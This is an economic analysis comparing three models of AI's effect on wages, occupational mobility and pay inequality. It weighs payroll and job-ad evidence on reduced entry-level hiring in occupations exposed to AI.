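A worker whose skill falls short of what a task requires is less productive at it. On a scale from 1 to 7, a shortfall of one point in one skill lowers productivity by 4.3 percent, and two points lower it by 16 percent. If AI reduces the requirement by one point, a worker who was two points short becomes about 14 percent more productive, while a worker who already met the requirement gains nothing.

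Only a shortfall matters, so the distance between two occupations depends on the direction of the move, as Neffke and colleagues argued it should. Simplification also brings occupations closer together. In Fan's model, AI changes the demand for each occupation but not the distances between them.

Language models rated each task for the AI scenarios. In the moderate scenario, AI saves 25 percent of working time on average and can take over 22 percent of tasks, at 27 percent lower cost. Average wages rise by 27.6 percent. Augmentation adds about 22 points and automation 8, while simplification subtracts 3 because people learn less when their tasks are easy. These figures compare an economy that has fully adjusted to AI with one without it, and are not annual growth rates.

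The ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24 percent. Simplification accounts for the entire decline, and without it inequality would rise slightly. The result therefore depends heavily on how accurately language models can identify which skills AI makes unnecessary. In an earlier version, Althoff and Reichardt (2025), the average gain was 24 percent.

### Where the disagreement comes from

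| | Carpena and Galle | Freund and Mann | Althoff and Reichardt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between occupations, σ | 1.34 | 2 | 1.57 |
| What makes moves easy | Sharing one of two nests | Using the same tasks | Having the required skills |
| Cost of switching | None | None | 29% of pay, for any move |
| Exposure | Tasks AI could at least halve in time | Tasks AI could do alone | Time saved, tasks automated, skills no longer needed |
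| Size of the gain | 25% for consultants, scaled by exposure | Just enough to adopt AI | 25% of time, plus 27% lower cost in automated tasks |
| Average wage change | +4.3% an hour | Small | +27.6% |

The largest differences in average pay come from assumptions about productivity. Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adopting AI, about a quarter of a worker's output, which they estimate from how many people use AI at work. This reduces the average wage gain from 27.6 percent to 0.3 percent, while the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 percent. No change in the substitution structure discussed so far moves average pay nearly as much.

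The ease of moving between occupations has a smaller effect. In Carpena and Galle's results, where elasticities within nests average about 3.7, the gap between technicians and mechanics is only 1.3 percentage points. Their formulas imply that the gap would widen to about 3 points if these elasticities were 1.10. Technicians' real pay would still rise, because the productivity gain raises everyone's pay by more than technicians lose relative to others.

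The value of σ affects who gains. Carpena and Galle set m at 2.1 for administrative services, well above their σ of 1.34, so these workers lose relative to others. With Freund and Mann's σ of 2, m and σ would be almost equal and most of this relative loss would disappear.

Only two of these comparisons change the structure alone. Fan replaces a uniform elasticity on the workers' side with skill distance. Althoff and Reichardt replace the single σ on the employers' side with nested CES. Their nests are industries, with an elasticity of 0.90 between occupations in the same industry and 2.98 between industries in the same sector. With nests, the effect on inequality is very similar and average wages rise slightly more. But these nests don't make bookkeeping a closer substitute for accounting than for welding, so the test doesn't show what would happen if employers could replace some occupations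 more easily than others.

Freund and Mann also run their model without the change in what jobs reward, and low earners then no longer gain more than high earners. This comparison isolates the effect of the change in job content, but it doesn't show how a uniform or nested substitution structure would change the result.

AI narrows pay differences in all three models, but for different reasons. In Carpena and Galle's model, less educated people tend to work in manual jobs that AI barely affects. Freund and Mann find that AI lowers the value of analytical skills, which high earners have more of. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI opens skilled jobs to less skilled people. The agreement is therefore weaker support for the prediction than it first appears, since evidence against one mechanism would not rule out the others.

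### What employment records show

The newest evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers through June 2026. It finds no widespread job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap for young workers was 15 percent in the paper's previous version, which used data through July 2025, according to Politis' *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*.

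The 19 percent is a relative figure, not the share of young workers who lost a job. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have taken an exposed job take a less exposed one instead. Exposed occupations then employ 90 and less exposed ones 110, a gap of 18 percent, although the same number of young people have jobs. The more easily people can move between occupations, the more a comparison like this overstates the loss of work.

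Other events could also have reduced entry-level hiring. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that rates affect overall employment but argue that rates don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately.

Job advertisements offer some support for simplification. Althoff and Reichardt measure how often American postings use words specific to a professional field. Before 2022, this measure of expertise followed parallel trends in occupations where they expect more simplification and those where they expect less. By early 2026, it had fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations, relative to an average occupation, in an occupation with expected simplification one standard deviation above average. Employers are asking for less expertise in these occupations, but the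 advertisements don't show whether they are hiring less skilled people.

In the payroll data, employers appear to be hiring fewer beginners in exposed occupations. We would expect them to hire more if AI mainly helped people who lack the required skills. One possible explanation is that AI has so far taken over many of the tasks beginners used to do, and that this outweighs the help it gives them with the rest.

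Radiology fits the pattern in Althoff and Reichardt's model better, but probably for a different reason. Between 2016 and 2024, the number of American radiologists grew by 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for all workers, while radiologists' pay grew more slowly than average. The model produces this combination when simplification lets more people do a job. But radiologists need a medical degree and years of training, so AI is unlikely to have enlarged the pool of qualified people that quickly, and most of the period predates ChatGPT.

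Earlier studies find larger declines where AI replaces workers than where it assists them. Carpena and Galle cite Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), who find that vacancies fell more in occupations where AI can more easily substitute for people. They also cite Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), who find that jobs and earnings declined for online freelancers in exposed fields. Carpena and Galle used this evidence to choose their range for m, so it can't also serve as a test of their model.

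In the 2025 version of their paper, Althoff and Reichardt compared their predictions with changes in occupations' shares of total pay after ChatGPT's release. About 8 percent of the predicted long-run shift had happened by mid-2025. Total pay combines wages and employment, so the comparison doesn't show whether wages, employment or both changed.

### Falling employment and steady pay

Wage data help distinguish between the explanations. The 2025 version of the payroll study found adjustment mostly in employment rather than pay, according to a summary by Business Data Solutions, *Brynjolfsson, Chandar & Chen — Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026).

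If wages are free to adjust, none of the three substitution structures predicts a large fall in employment without a fall in relative pay. In all of them, workers leave an occupation because it pays less than the alternatives, so this pattern would require an infinite θ. The table shows what a 19 percent fall in employment would imply, with σ at 1.34. The calculation assumes that young workers in exposed occupations form a separate labor market and that AI caused the whole gap.

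| | Change in relative pay | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Employers don't change pay | 0 | 19% |
| Uniform elasticity, θ = 3.12 | −6.5% | 26% |
| All occupations with the same skill affected, θ = 1.10 | −17% | 37% |

These values of θ describe changes over 20 years. Over three or four years, pay should fall further, which makes steady pay even harder to explain.

Wage rigidity is a simpler explanation. If employers can't or won't cut pay, they cut jobs instead, and employment falls by the full loss of tasks. The reallocation elasticity θ then doesn't affect how many jobs disappear, and a researcher estimating it from these data would mistake rigid wages for very mobile workers. Among people who don't get the jobs, those who can easily do something else will still find work sooner. Freelancers' earnings fell where jobs did. Their rates may have fallen, since prices in that market change with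 every contract, but fewer jobs would lower earnings even if rates stayed the same.

Rigid pay doesn't explain why the gap is so much larger for young workers. Carpena and Galle estimate that workers under 33 change occupations more readily than those over 46. But if pay in exposed occupations fell equally for all ages, their elasticities imply that a 19 percent fall in employment among the younger group would accompany a fall among the older group of 5 percent, using the elasticities between nests, or 12 percent, using those within nests. The difference in mobility may explain part of the age pattern, but this explanation also requires pay to fall.

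Reduced hiring accounts for the age pattern more directly. If people enter an occupation at 22 and stay for 40 years, and employers cut hiring by 20 percent for three and a half years without dismissing anyone, employment falls by about 18 percent among 22- to 25-year-olds, because nearly all of them were due to start in that period. It falls by less than 2 percent in the occupation as a whole. Reduced hiring would also be consistent with the lack of widespread job losses, and with the Norwegian finding that occupations can shrink without many people having to leave them.

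Average pay may also understate the fall in wages if employers turn away the weakest applicants. If this selection hid half of the fall, as it did in Fan's data on earlier automation, the visible fall with a uniform θ of 3.12 would shrink from 6.5 percent to a little over 3 percent. Fan corrects for selection by following people within the same job, but this doesn't work for new hires, who have no earlier pay in the job to compare.

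Even a precise estimate of the pay gap between exposed and less exposed occupations would not be enough to choose between uniform, nested and distance-based models, because the less exposed group includes both jobs that resemble exposed ones and jobs that do not. If young people who would have become accountants crowd into moderately exposed office and sales jobs, starting pay should weaken there before it does in construction. A uniform model predicts the same pressure on both, but an average over all less exposed occupations would hide any difference between them.
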